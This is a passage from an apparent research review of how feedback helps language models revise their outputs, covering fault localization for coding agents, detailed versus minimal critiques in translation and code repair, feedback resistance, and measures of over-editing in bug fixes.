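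The researchers then looked at the 209 tasks that the system still failed. In 21 of them, it had found the right files, functions and lines but still wrote a bad patch. In 175, it had the wrong lines. Supplying the correct files, functions and lines fixed 33 of those 175, and more than four in five still failed. The 33 may overstate the benefit, because the researchers didn't run a plain retry for comparison.

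Sometimes a less precise pointer worked better. In 70 of the failures, the system had the right files but the wrong functions, and supplying the true functions didn't help. When the model received only the right files, it fixed 9 of the 70. One of those 9 fixes required a new method in Django. Given the whole file, the model followed the pattern of the neighboring methods and included an `alias` parameter. When the prompt emphasized particular functions, the model left the parameter out and the patch failed. Some of the 9 may have succeeded only because the model got another attempt.

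### Giving agents a list of suspicious places

An agent can look for the bug itself, so it may gain less from being told where the bug is. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested six recent localization methods built on language models. They used SWE-bench Verified to test the three methods that start from a bug report, and Defects4J, a collection of 854 bugs in Java programs, to test the three that start from a failing test.

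Three fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrote the repairs. Each worked as an agent whose only tool was a command line. Each agent attempted every bug once without help and once per method, with that method's list of suspicious places in its instructions. The agents could always read and edit the whole project. This produced 16,248 repair attempts and 18 comparisons between guided and unguided agents.

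With the lists, the share of bugs fixed fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The largest drop was 4.45 percentage points (38 fewer fixes out of 854), for Gemini with a method called SoapFL. The one increase was 0.40 percentage points (two more fixes out of 500). None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The 17 drops in 18 comparisons are weaker evidence of harm than they would be if the comparisons were independent. The three methods tested with each model on each benchmark share one unguided run, so a lucky unguided run would make all three look bad. The lists clearly didn't produce a consistent improvement, and they may have done slight harm.

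Many individual results changed even where the totals barely moved. With a method called LocAgent, Gemini solved 41 tasks it had failed without help and failed 44 it had previously solved. Some of these changes would happen between any two runs, and Shi and colleagues ran each condition only once.

The lists did make the search shorter. In 88.6 to 99.4 percent of cases, agents without the lists opened a file that the developers had changed, and the lists hardly affected that rate. But the agents that reached such a file got there sooner with the lists in all 18 comparisons, by up to two steps on average. In 16 of the 18, they also used fewer tokens for the repair, by up to 31.3 percent.

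Producing the lists took more tokens than it saved in 13 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case, Luna with a method called OrcaLoca, total use including localization more than doubled, from 138,700 to 318,700 tokens per task. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million tokens per SWE-bench task without help, which left more room for savings, and LocAgent reduced its total by 16.4 percent.

### When every suggested file is wrong

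Each comparison also included between 7 and 206 bugs for which none of the suggested files matched the developers' patch. Agents still started with one of the suggested files in 34.5 to 100 percent of these cases. Of the agents that did so, between 34.8 and 95.9 percent later opened a file that the developers had changed.

Recovery depended heavily on the model. On the Java bugs, DeepSeek recovered in 88 to 95 percent of these cases and Gemini in only 35 to 49 percent. This matters when choosing a localization tool, because a list that delays one agent by a few steps may leave another stuck.

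Shi and colleagues read 40 attempts in which every suggested location was wrong. Some agents got past the bad suggestion by following function calls from the suggested code to the real fault. Others found evidence against the suggestion or went back to clues in the bug report. The agent made its main change outside the suggested code in 17 attempts, and 13 of those repairs passed the tests. In the other 23, it made its main change in the suggested code, and 9 still passed.

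Many bugs have more than one workable repair, which makes those 9 successes less surprising. When Shi and colleagues compared successful patches for the same bug by the same model, the patches changed different lines in 39.3 percent of SWE-bench cases and 44.7 percent of Defects4J cases. In about a tenth of cases, the patches changed different files.

Some repairs don't change any existing line. In 20 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and 28.8 percent of the Defects4J bugs, the developers' fix only added code.

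### Giving agents the true location

The six methods made mistakes, so their results can't show how much a correct pointer would help. Shi and colleagues tested that separately with GPT-5.6 Luna, taking the correct files and functions from the developers' patches. They also tested a description of the bug's cause, written by an agent that had seen the patch but was told not to mention the location or the fix.

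Bug reports often name the failing function or quote an error message, which gives an agent a place to start. In another test, the researchers had an agent rewrite all 500 SWE-bench Verified reports to remove direct clues to the bug's location while keeping the description of what went wrong. They also used 480 tasks whose bug reports included images and 221 larger bugs whose patches changed 3.85 files on average.

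The table shows the share of tasks that Luna fixed.

| Guidance | Original reports | Location clues removed | Reports with images | Larger bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% | 33.3% | 50.2% |
| True files | 74.2% | 72.4% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| True functions | 76.2% | 73.0% | 35.2% | 53.8% |
| Cause | 77.8% | 75.4% | 40.0% | 52.9% |
| True functions and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% | 42.1% | 52.9% |

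The true files added only 0.8 points (four tasks) with the original reports, but 4.0 points (20 tasks) with the clues removed. With the true functions, Luna scored 73.0 percent on the rewritten reports, almost exactly its score on the originals without help. The pointer seems mainly to have restored information from the original reports. Rewriting may also have removed other useful details, despite instructions to keep them.

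Describing the cause helped more than giving the location in every column except the one for larger bugs, where the two differed by only two tasks. Doing both gave the best results in the first three columns. But a good description of the cause can reveal much of the repair without stating it. For example, a reader told that the pen program "uses the wrong number of pens given away" knows roughly what to look for and what to change.

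Supplying the true locations saved tokens on all four sets of tasks, including those where it barely increased the number of fixes. Given the true functions, Luna used 26.7 percent fewer tokens for repairs with the original reports and 39.2 percent fewer with the clues removed. These savings do not account for the work of finding the locations, which came from the developers' patches in this experiment.

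### Why the results seem to conflict

The right location made a huge difference in the FLACOCO test, because the model couldn't see the faulty function without it. It made very little difference in the tests with agents. There, GPT-5 mini already had the faulty files and the bug report, so the line numbers added little that it couldn't work out for itself.

Agents usually had a good place to start as well. Shi and colleagues read 40 attempts by agents that had no list of suspicious places. In 30 of them, the agent began by searching for a name that appeared in the bug report or the failing test. In seven, it went straight to a file identified in the report or test, and in the other three it guessed the name of the faulty class from the name of the test. Most then read further into the code before changing it, and 13 of the 40 revised their first idea of where the fault was.

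Bugs that are easier to locate also tend to be easier to fix. Without seeing the ranked list of locations from a method called AutoFL, Luna had a success rate of 79.2 percent on bugs where AutoFL ranked a correct location first, and 63.0 percent on bugs where AutoFL found no correct location. Automatic pointers are therefore most reliable on the bugs that the agent is more likely to fix without them. This pattern could also make a localization method look more helpful than it is, since agents would fix more of the bugs it locates correctly even if they ignored its output.

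False pointers can then cancel the small gains from true ones. Luna fixed 11 fewer SWE-bench tasks with OrcaLoca's lists than without them. The reported rates make it possible to see where those 11 fixes went:

| OrcaLoca's list | Tasks | Fixed without the list | Fixed with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct location first | 351 | 278 | 281 |
| Correct location further down | 43 | 25 | 24 |
| No correct location | 106 | 64 | 51 |

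Agents fixed about 0.9 more bugs per 100 tasks when a correct location was at the top of the list, but about 12.3 fewer when the list had no correct location. If those rates held, and leaving aside the middle group, OrcaLoca would have to be right about 93 percent of the time to break even. This was the largest loss from lists with no correct location in any of the 18 comparisons, so the break-even point is probably lower for other combinations. Still, agents did worse in 16 of the 18 comparisons when the list had no correct location, while their results with a correct location at the top improved in about half.

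Automatic localization may still help an agent. Shi and colleagues describe another method, SHERLOC, that supplies findings about the bug along with its location. Its developers reported that it improved repairs on average, though not for every agent and model. Stronger agents than the three in this study would probably need less help finding the fault and recover more easily from a bad suggestion, so localization could help them either more or less.

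Shi and colleagues suggest running localization only when a bug report contains few clues or an agent is struggling to find the relevant code. That would save resources on easy bugs and avoid giving wrong locations to agents that are already looking in the right place. They haven't tested this, because agents in their experiments always received the list before starting. The approach would also require a reliable way to tell when an agent is struggling.

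## Whether the location or the explanation does the work

In Shi and colleagues' bug-fixing tests, describing the cause usually helped more than giving the true location, and doing both usually worked best. But a description of the cause often hints at where the bug is and how to fix it, so we can't tell from those results which part of the description the model used. Most studies of detailed feedback have this problem, because a critic who explains an error normally also locates it and suggests a correction, as the "specific" feedback in *Self-Refine* did.

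### The experiment that would separate them

A study could separate the ingredients by collecting a few thousand wrong outputs in which experts had located and explained every error. One model would revise each output several times, starting afresh each time, with one more piece of true feedback than before. For the pen problem, the pieces would be:

1. The answer is wrong.
2. The error is in step 2.
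3. It is a mistake in subtraction.
4. The step takes away 2 pens instead of 4.
5. The step should read 36 − 4 = 32.

The study would also need three controls. A plain retry would measure how much another attempt helps by itself. Pointing the model to a step that doesn't contain the error would test whether it uses the location at all. Giving it a diagnosis without a step number would test whether the location still matters once the model knows what is wrong. This last control only works on long outputs, because in a short one the diagnosis makes the step obvious.

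If a model corrects about half of its outputs, a study that uses separate outputs for each condition needs about 2,100 outputs per condition for a difference of three percentage points to be statistically significant. Reusing the same outputs in every condition lowers that number, because every kind of feedback is then tested on the same hard outputs.

Nobody seems to have run the whole sequence, but several studies have run parts of it.

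### Adding the location

*LLMRefine* contains the test closest to the ideal experiment. Its critic learned from errors that people had marked in translations, and PaLM 2 uses the critic's feedback to rewrite each translation. On about 17,000 translations that the critic had flagged, it compared a message saying only that the translation contained errors with messages that added their location, severity and type.

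For Chinese to English, adding the location raised the average score by 0.7 points on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality. Adding the error's severity or type each helped further, and all three together worked best. The full feedback also raised the rate at which errors disappeared, by 17 percent for Chinese to English and 13 percent for English to German. This rate is less trustworthy than the MetricX score because the same critic marked the errors and judged whether they were gone.

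*LLMRefine* also compared the full feedback with simpler messages on other kinds of text. The table covers only outputs that the critic flagged. The translation columns give MetricX scores, and the other two give ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

| Feedback | Chinese to English | English to German | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 66.1 | 77.0 | 17.6 | 25.2 |
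| Request to improve | 67.7 | 77.1 | 19.2 | 25.5 |
| Verdict | 67.6 | 77.9 | 21.6 | 26.0 |
| Quality score | 67.5 | 77.2 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| Location, type and severity | 68.8 | 78.6 | 26.1 | 28.1 |

A quality score did about as well as a verdict, which makes sense, since a model can't tell from a score of 70 out of 100 what to change. Detailed feedback beat the verdict in every column, by 0.7 to 4.5 points. Professional bilingual annotators who compared the German translations preferred the one revised with detailed feedback in 34 percent of cases and the one revised with a verdict in 18 percent, and called the rest equal.

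Only about 30 percent of the characters the critic marked fell inside errors that people had marked, though this may understate the critic's accuracy, because human annotators also disagree about where a bad phrase begins and ends. When the researchers replaced the critic's marks with human ones, the revised translations scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, on top of gains of 2.2 and 2.8 points. Perhaps a mark only has to be near the error, since a reviser that rewrites the whole sentence will fix it. Or perhaps much of the gain came from telling the reviser the type and severity of the error.

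Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, found much less benefit from marking the error. They gave two small open models, Llama 2 7B and 13B, translations in which people had marked a single error. In one, the German for "The newer items are bagged only" meant something like "New items are only provided with luggage." The model received a plain request to improve the translation, a score such as 85 out of 100, or the marked words with the error's type and severity.

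Every kind of feedback improved the translations a little, and marking the errors had no clear advantage over the plain request. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt helped more than changing the feedback did, and brought most kinds of feedback to about the same level. The marks came from different sources that rarely agreed. In samples of 200 translations, one automatic tool's marks matched the human ones in only 24 to 42. If swapping one set of marks for the other made little difference, the models' output probably didn't depend much on either.

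This changed when Ki and Carpuat trained one copy of the 7B model to revise translations from marked errors and another with the plain request. On BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1, the copy trained on marked errors scored higher in all three language pairs: 0.53 against 0.47 for Chinese to English, 0.56 against 0.52 for English to German, and 0.51 against 0.46 for English to Russian. These gains are larger than correcting one phrase per sentence would explain, and human annotators reported that the trained model also rewrote other parts of the sentence to sound more natural. For English to German, the untrained model had already scored 0.58 with ten examples in its prompt, which is higher than either trained copy.

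The choice of reviser may explain the different results. PaLM 2 was much more capable than Llama 2 7B, and a small model may need training before it can act on feedback such as "there is an error at these words."

A result from database queries also suggests that locating the error helps. *ErrorLLM* (2026), a system that detects and corrects errors in model-written queries, got 66.2 percent of queries right on a standard benchmark. When the researchers removed the step that locates the error but kept the detector, it got 62.2 percent right.

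### Adding the reason and the fix

*Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of adding an explanation to the location of an error. In its method, a detector checks each sentence of a summary against the source document, a critic comments on the sentences that fail, and a reviser edits the summary while changing as little as possible. In a full comment, the critic quotes the faulty words, explains why they are wrong and suggests a replacement.

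One critic was trained to write the full comment and another to give only the location, and Llama 3 8B revised the summaries in both cases. GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of the summaries from 1 to 5. On summaries of interviews, the location alone raised the average rating by 0.19 and the full comment by 0.39. On a second set of summaries, the gains were 0.04 and 0.19. So the explanation helps a small model even when it has the source document and could in principle look up the facts itself.

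Full comments made less difference for GPT-4. When it received the flagged summaries with only a general instruction to make them accurate, its revisions gained 0.47 on the interviews and 0.27 on the second set, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 with full comments. On the second set, the share of summaries that passed the detector rose by 22.8 points with comments and 5.5 points without them. But this measure is biased, because the comments covered exactly the sentences that the detector had flagged.

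Wadhwa and colleagues also tried critics that other researchers had trained to assess a text as a whole. With Llama 3 as the reviser, these holistic critiques changed the rating on the interviews by between −0.15 and +0.09, far below the 0.39 from the detailed comments. Some of that gap arises because these critiques tended to focus on missing details even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

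None of these comparisons separates the reason from the suggested fix. The fix can account for much of the benefit, as it did for Qwen3-8B when Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors, and for the small models that Choi and colleagues tested on graduate-level science. The reason can also help a larger model more than a smaller one, as Samanta and colleagues found.

Studies of prose may also underrate detailed feedback because of how they grade the revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected 205 cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed an error only when it received feedback. When they asked a stronger model to choose the better of the two revisions, with and without the fix, it chose the corrected one only 54.6 percent of the time. Model judges seem to give general polish about as much weight as a corrected fact, so a study that relies on them could miss a real gain.

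### Explanations from critics who may be wrong

A critic that has to work out the reason will sometimes get it wrong. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested how much such mistakes matter in program repair. When a program fails a test, it produces an error message. A critic then explains the failure, and a reviser rewrites the code using the message and the explanation. The reviser always has the error message, so any difference in results comes from the explanation.

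When GPT-4 explained its own failures, 33.3 percent of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6 percent when people wrote the explanations. GPT-3.5 also did better with explanations from GPT-4, a stronger model, than it did with its own explanations or by writing the same number of new programs from scratch.

GPT-4's own explanations helped little more than plain retries. Writing ten programs and repairing each failure once succeeded 1.05 times as often as writing 20 fresh programs. Writing two programs and repairing each ten times did slightly worse than writing 22 fresh ones. The human study showed that the reviser could have fixed many more programs with better feedback, but the study was small and doesn't show whether people were better than GPT-4 at finding the bug, explaining it or suggesting a repair.

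A larger comparison had similar results. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five models 572 faulty Python programs with several kinds of feedback. GPT-4o mini wrote two sets of explanations, one without seeing the correct program and one after seeing it. The table shows the share of programs repaired at the first attempt, averaged over the five models.

| Feedback | Repaired |
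|---|---|
| Explanation by a critic that hadn't seen the correct program | 48.8% |
| Warnings from a program that checks code without running it | 49.2% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Results of failing tests | 57.9% |
| Explanation by a critic that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
| Verdict, warnings, tests and the better explanation together | 63.6% |

Seeing the answer moved the same critic's explanations from worse than a bare verdict to nearly the best feedback in the table. Some of that 14-point gain must come from the critic passing on parts of the correct program. But the 4.3-point loss compared with a verdict, when the critic hadn't seen the answer, is harder to dismiss. Its explanations then contained nothing the reviser couldn't have worked out, and its mistakes misled the reviser. The critic was also weaker than most of the models receiving its feedback,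 including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so a better critic might have done no harm.

In one example, a program called a function with too many arguments. The failing test showed the mismatch, and the model removed the extra argument. The less informed critic's explanation raised several other possible problems, and the model wrote a more complicated program that still made the faulty call. The automatic warnings also did worse than a verdict on average, even though they point to exact lines. In this example they flagged unused arguments, and the model's partial fix left the original mistake.

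Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated an earlier version of this experiment with two of the models. The uninformative explanations again did worse than the verdict, scoring 50.2 percent versus 57.5 percent for GPT-4o and 56.0 percent versus 62.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the study reused the original feedback, it confirms how the revisers respond to those explanations but provides little evidence about explanations in general.

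Their new experiment with Java is more informative on that point. GPT-4o mini planted errors in 50 programs, wrote the explanations and made the repairs. For errors that stopped the program from compiling, it fixed 92 percent with a verdict and 78 percent with an explanation, a statistically significant difference. For errors in logic, it fixed 86 percent with a verdict, 82 percent with a failing test and 74 percent with an explanation, and none of those differences was significant. The tests probably helped less than in Python because they reported only that a condition was false, without the expected value, and so gave the model little more information than a verdict.

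### Stating the rule that the program broke

Failing tests can also report the same failure in different ways. *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary failing case, which gives the input, expected output and actual output, to a statement of the general rule that the output broke. For a sorting program, the rule might be that no number in the output can be smaller than the one before it.

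For the pen program, the failing case would show that the answer should be 4 but came out as 4.25. A rule might require that the pens shared out and the pens given away add up to the pens bought. The program's answer implies that 34 pens were shared out and 4 given away, a total of 38, but only 36 were bought. Neither message mentions a line of code, but the rule shows that two pens too many are left, which makes the error in the subtraction easy to find.

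On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, models solved 28.1 percent before revision, 32.0 percent after seeing a failing case and 36.2 percent after seeing the rule their program violated. The rule follows from the problem description, which the model already had. Stating it seems to give the model part of the diagnosis by linking a wrong output to the requirement it violates. It may also discourage the model from writing a patch that handles only the failing case.

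Many inputs can reveal the same bug, and He and colleagues also found that short ones helped the model more than long ones. On easy problems, the shortest failing input raised the success rate by 13.2 points and the longest by 9.1. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. The longer input technically contains more information, but the model has to trace more steps to find what went wrong.

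Critics can produce this kind of feedback without knowing the right answer, since checking a rule is often easier than solving the problem. In a test on 100 problems, one model wrote correct programs for 63 percent but was right 87 percent of the time when judging whether programs were correct. Discarding rules that contradicted the published tests raised that accuracy to 93 percent. The full system finds a broken rule, picks the shortest example and asks for a repair, up to five times. With Claude Sonnet 4, it raised the success rate on another set of contest problems from 42.1 to 55.9 percent, while the best other method reached 49.9. The system supplies many extra tests as well as clearer feedback, so this gain is weaker evidence about the value of explanations than the direct comparison.

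### When nearly complete feedback fails

If explanations alone were enough to correct errors, a model given a correct and detailed one should nearly always succeed. *Feedback Friction* tested this on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts in the prompt.

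The simplest feedback was only that the answer was wrong. The more detailed feedback came from a critic that had the correct answer and, where one existed, the worked solution. The critic identified the wrong steps or explained how to reach the right answer, and a filter masked the answer itself. The critic was the model itself in one condition and GPT-4.1 mini in another.

Three Llama models did better with critiques they wrote themselves than when told only that they were wrong, and better still with critiques by GPT-4.1 mini. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 22 correct (73.3 percent) using GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, compared with 14 when told only that it was wrong. Llama 4 Scout gained ten problems and Llama 3.3 gained eight. On GPQA, a science test, the gains ranged from 6.6 to 13.1 points.

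GPQA has four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt. But Maverick, told only whether each answer was right, reached about 86 percent accuracy after ten rounds. The models often kept choosing the same one or two options after the feedback had ruled them out.

Detailed feedback only partly solved this problem. The researchers estimated the accuracy each model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, even the best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, stayed 15 to 25 points below that level, and on GPQA the gap was 3 to 8 points. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

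Another model, o4-mini, classified the failures that Claude 3.7 still had at the end by cause. On the four tasks reported, it attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures to Claude not incorporating clear and accurate feedback, which the study calls "feedback resistance", and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with its classifications on 96 percent of a sample. It's hard to tell from a transcript, though, whether a model ignored a correction or tried to follow it and failed.

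One of the printed examples is also questionable, because its answer key may be wrong. Llama 4 Scout answered that the Green Revolution began with wheat. The critic replied that a different cereal came first, and the model answered wheat again. Wheat is a defensible answer, since histories of the Green Revolution usually start with Norman Borlaug's wheat breeding in Mexico.

The researchers tested several explanations for the gap:

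- Models that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them.
- Models did not resist feedback more on familiar subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views.
- Problems that needed more steps were barely harder to correct.
- Different models got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone can't be responsible.

Making the answers more random in each round hardly helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried did help, though accuracy still fell short of the estimated ceiling. This suggests that models get stuck partly because they repeat themselves. The wrong attempts in the prompt could be a cause, as Cheng and colleagues' work on wrong drafts would predict, but *Feedback Friction* didn't test removing them.

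Some of the rest is probably because the models couldn't do the task. No model got above 20 percent on an unusual form of multiplication in base 16, where the critic also made mistakes. The feedback hid the intermediate products so that the task wouldn't turn into addition. A model that can't do the multiplication won't get the right product even if it's told exactly which one is wrong.

Summaries are different because a reviser can often copy the correction straight into the text. Wadhwa and colleagues checked 50 revisions by hand and found that GPT-4 had followed 92 percent of the critic's points, a trained Llama 3 had followed 96 percent, and a trained Llama 2 had followed 69 percent.

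### When a pointer is enough

The location alone should be enough when the error is obvious to a model that looks in the right place. A competent model told that step 2 is wrong can correct 36 − 4 = 34 without an explanation. The same is largely true of a mistranslated phrase when the prompt includes the original sentence, or a wrong date when it includes the source document. These errors are also largely independent, so the model can fix one without reworking the rest. The better results in *LLMRefine* come from this kind of task. A strong model may find such errors without being told where they are, as GPT-4 did with the summaries.

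When the marked text looks right, the model revising it needs to know why it's wrong. Suppose a program adds 5 percent tax and the customer wanted 6. Saying "Line 12 is wrong" won't help much, because the line has no visible mistake and the right rate isn't in the code. A failing test with an expected value would supply the missing fact, and so would stating the rule that the line breaks. A longer explanation wouldn't help much if it left out the rate.

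Missing material is a similar case. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted errors at known stages in agents that keep notes on a long conversation and answer questions from them, then told the model only that its answers were wrong. When the notes left out a fact, the model traced the failure to the right stage 68 percent of the time but recovered the right answer only 30 percent of the time. When the notes distorted a fact, the figures were 57 and 67 percent. An omitted fact is probably harder to recover because the notes contain no trace of it. Given only these verdicts, the model also attributed failures to its final answering step at first, and it did not identify the notes as the most frequent source until the fifth round.

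Essays and reports have omissions too. *RefineBench* (2025) graded answers from 34 models against a checklist. Most of the models made no substantial progress over five turns when the request to revise didn't say which items were missing.

When a model can't carry out a step, even a correct explanation of the error may not be enough. It needs the corrected step or a different method. This was the case in much of *InT* and on the hard science questions that Choi and colleagues used.

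A critic also has to consider how likely each part of its feedback is to be correct. In the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined, the suggested fix was unsuitable about twice as often as the location was wrong. A critic that has found a suspicious step but can't explain it might therefore do better to give only the location. *FeedbackEval* partly supports this, since unreliable explanations led to worse results than no explanation. But it didn't test a correct location with and without a bad explanation, so it can't show how much leaving out the explanation would help a reviser.

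## Over-editing

Researchers call it over-editing when a model fixes the right error but changes far more than the error requires. The usual scores don't measure this, because a program that passes its tests counts as repaired whether the model changed one line or sixty. Someone still has to read the unneeded changes and decide whether they are safe, since they can break parts that were right, including behavior that no test checks.

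Pointing to the error might prevent over-editing by showing the model what to change and, by implication, what to leave alone. It might also backfire if the model rebuilds everything around the marked spot, or if the marked spot is too small and the model changes nothing outside it. These possibilities concern patches more than restarts, which deliberately discard everything after the error.

### How small a fix could have been

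To judge whether an edit is too large, we need to know how small it could have been. A developer's own patch may not show this, because it may include unrelated tidying. Researchers therefore plant an error in a correct program, so that undoing the planted change is a fix of known size. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small errors, such as a flipped comparison or an off-by-one index, in each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the functions needed only one token changed, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

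A large edit is a good but imperfect sign of over-editing, because some large edits are valid alternative fixes. For example, a model might store a number in a named variable instead of correcting it in place, and many programmers would prefer that. In a study by Zhu and colleagues, an annotator read 100 passing repairs with unusually large edits and found unnecessary changes in 79. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes, and 4 were unclear.

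Whether a large change is over-editing also depends on the request. Someone who asks for a function to be reorganized or made more robust wants a large change. Zhu and colleagues exclude such requests and study only local repairs.

### Two measures on one small program

Suppose the pen problem is a function with this body:

```
total = 3 * 12
left = total - 2
return left / 8
```

It should return 4, and the only mistake is the 2 in the second line. One repair changes the 2 to a 4. Another adds the line `given = 4` and changes the faulty line to `left = total - given`. A third changes the 2 to a 4 and adds two lines that return 0 if `left` is negative.

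Zhu and colleagues measure the excess edit distance. They split each program into tokens and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the faulty program into the repaired one. They divide this count by the length of the longer program and subtract the same figure for the minimal fix:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C),

where C is the faulty program, M the model's repair and G the minimal fix. The faulty program has 14 tokens and the minimal fix changes one, so d(G, C) is 1/14, or 0.071. The third repair has 21 tokens and takes eight edits, so d(M, C) is 8/21, or 0.381. Its excess distance is 0.31.

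*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts lines instead. Edit precision is the share of changed lines that the repair needed. Bug recall is the share of bugs that the changes fix. To decide whether a model fixed a particular bug, the benchmark inserts the model's edit into a version of the program in which all the other bugs are already fixed, then runs the tests. The third repair changed one necessary line and added two unnecessary ones, so its precision is one third and its recall is 1.

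| Repair | Token edits | Excess distance | Edit precision | Bug recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the 2 to a 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Put the 4 in a new variable | 4 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the 2 to a 4 and add a check | 8 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 1 |

The measures give different results for the second repair. It changes two lines where one would do, but the two changes depend on each other. Chai and colleagues allow up to two extra lines per bug on their main test if the fix depends on them, so the repair keeps full precision. Excess distance has no such allowance. It also depends on the length of the program, so the same check added to a 100-line program would barely raise it.

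Both measures match human judgment fairly well. Zhu and colleagues had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of repairs. In 94.8 percent of the pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority found the repair with the smaller excess distance easier to review. Chai and colleagues had experienced programmers rate how targeted each repair was, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.72 with edit precision.

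### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One function in Zhu and colleagues' paper contains an off-by-one error that changing a single line fixes. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, data type conversions, handling of missing values and code to resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among the models that solved this task in all five attempts, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

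The main experiment covered 50 settings, each a model with or without extended reasoning. Every setting ran once with a plain request to fix the function and once with the same request plus the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows four models without extended reasoning and the average of all 50 settings.

| Model | Passed, plain | Excess, plain | Passed, "keep" | Excess, "keep" |
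|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 93.2% | 0.056 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 88.0% | 0.082 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 83.5% | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 78.2% | 0.285 |
| Average | 81.5% | 0.195 | 83.7% | 0.131 |

The added words reduced the excess distance in all 50 settings and raised the pass rate in 40, by 2.3 points on average. Models can evidently make smaller edits than they do by default.

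Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can pass many tests and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 does. But in their full results, settings with larger edits tended to fail more often. With the plain request, the five settings with the smallest excess distances passed 90 to 92 percent of the tasks, and the five with the largest passed 71 to 77 percent. This is probably because every unneeded change can break something, which could also explain why asking for smaller edits raised the pass rate.

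Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing. In one family of open models, the excess distance rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter version.

GPT-5.5 labeled the kinds of over-editing in 530 passing repairs that had an excess distance of at least 0.5, and four other models largely agreed with its labels on a sample. About 64 percent of the repairs added broad checks or fallbacks, 63 percent solved the task again in a different way, and 35 percent changed what the function returned or did. In one of the last group, the original program wrote each measurement of processor use on its own line of a file, and GPT-5.5's repair wrote a single list at the end. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

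### Passing tests without precise edits

Chai and colleagues asked for minimal edits from the start and still found large differences between models. Their main set has 5,751 programs with one to four single-line bugs each, and it allows two extra lines per bug. A harder set has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, some of them in files from real projects. It allows only one extra line per bug.

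| Set | Model | Edit precision | Bug recall | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Main | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Main | DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Main | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Harder | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Harder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Harder | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
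| Harder | GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same pass rate on the main set, but about 60 percent of the lines that GPT-5.1-Codex changed didn't need to change. Its recall was also lower than its pass rate. A program that passes every test should have no bugs left, so recall was lower mostly because GPT-5.1-Codex rewrote so much code that the scoring couldn't match its changes to individual bugs.

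Newer models edit more precisely. On the harder set, GPT-5.5 scored almost 24 points above GPT-5.1-Codex but was still 17 points below the two leaders. When Chai and colleagues dropped the request for minimal edits, precision fell sharply for every model they tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20 percent.

Feedback from tests didn't make the edits more precise. On 500 of the programs, models could revise their work up to three times. They saw either only their failed attempts or also the tests and error messages. Pass rates and recall rose in both cases, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower with the test results than without them. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50 percent precision with full access to the tests.

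A failing test is good evidence that something is wrong, and in earlier experiments it often helped models repair a function. But it doesn't identify any correct lines that the model should keep. After failing once, a model may also treat replacing more code as the safer option. Either would explain why this feedback helps models repair code without reducing over-editing.

Rewriting may also hide errors. Chai and colleagues submitted 216 repairs that had passed their tests to LeetCode, a programming site that runs larger hidden test suites. Only four failed. Those four had a mean precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the rest, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

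### Whether a pointer keeps the edit small

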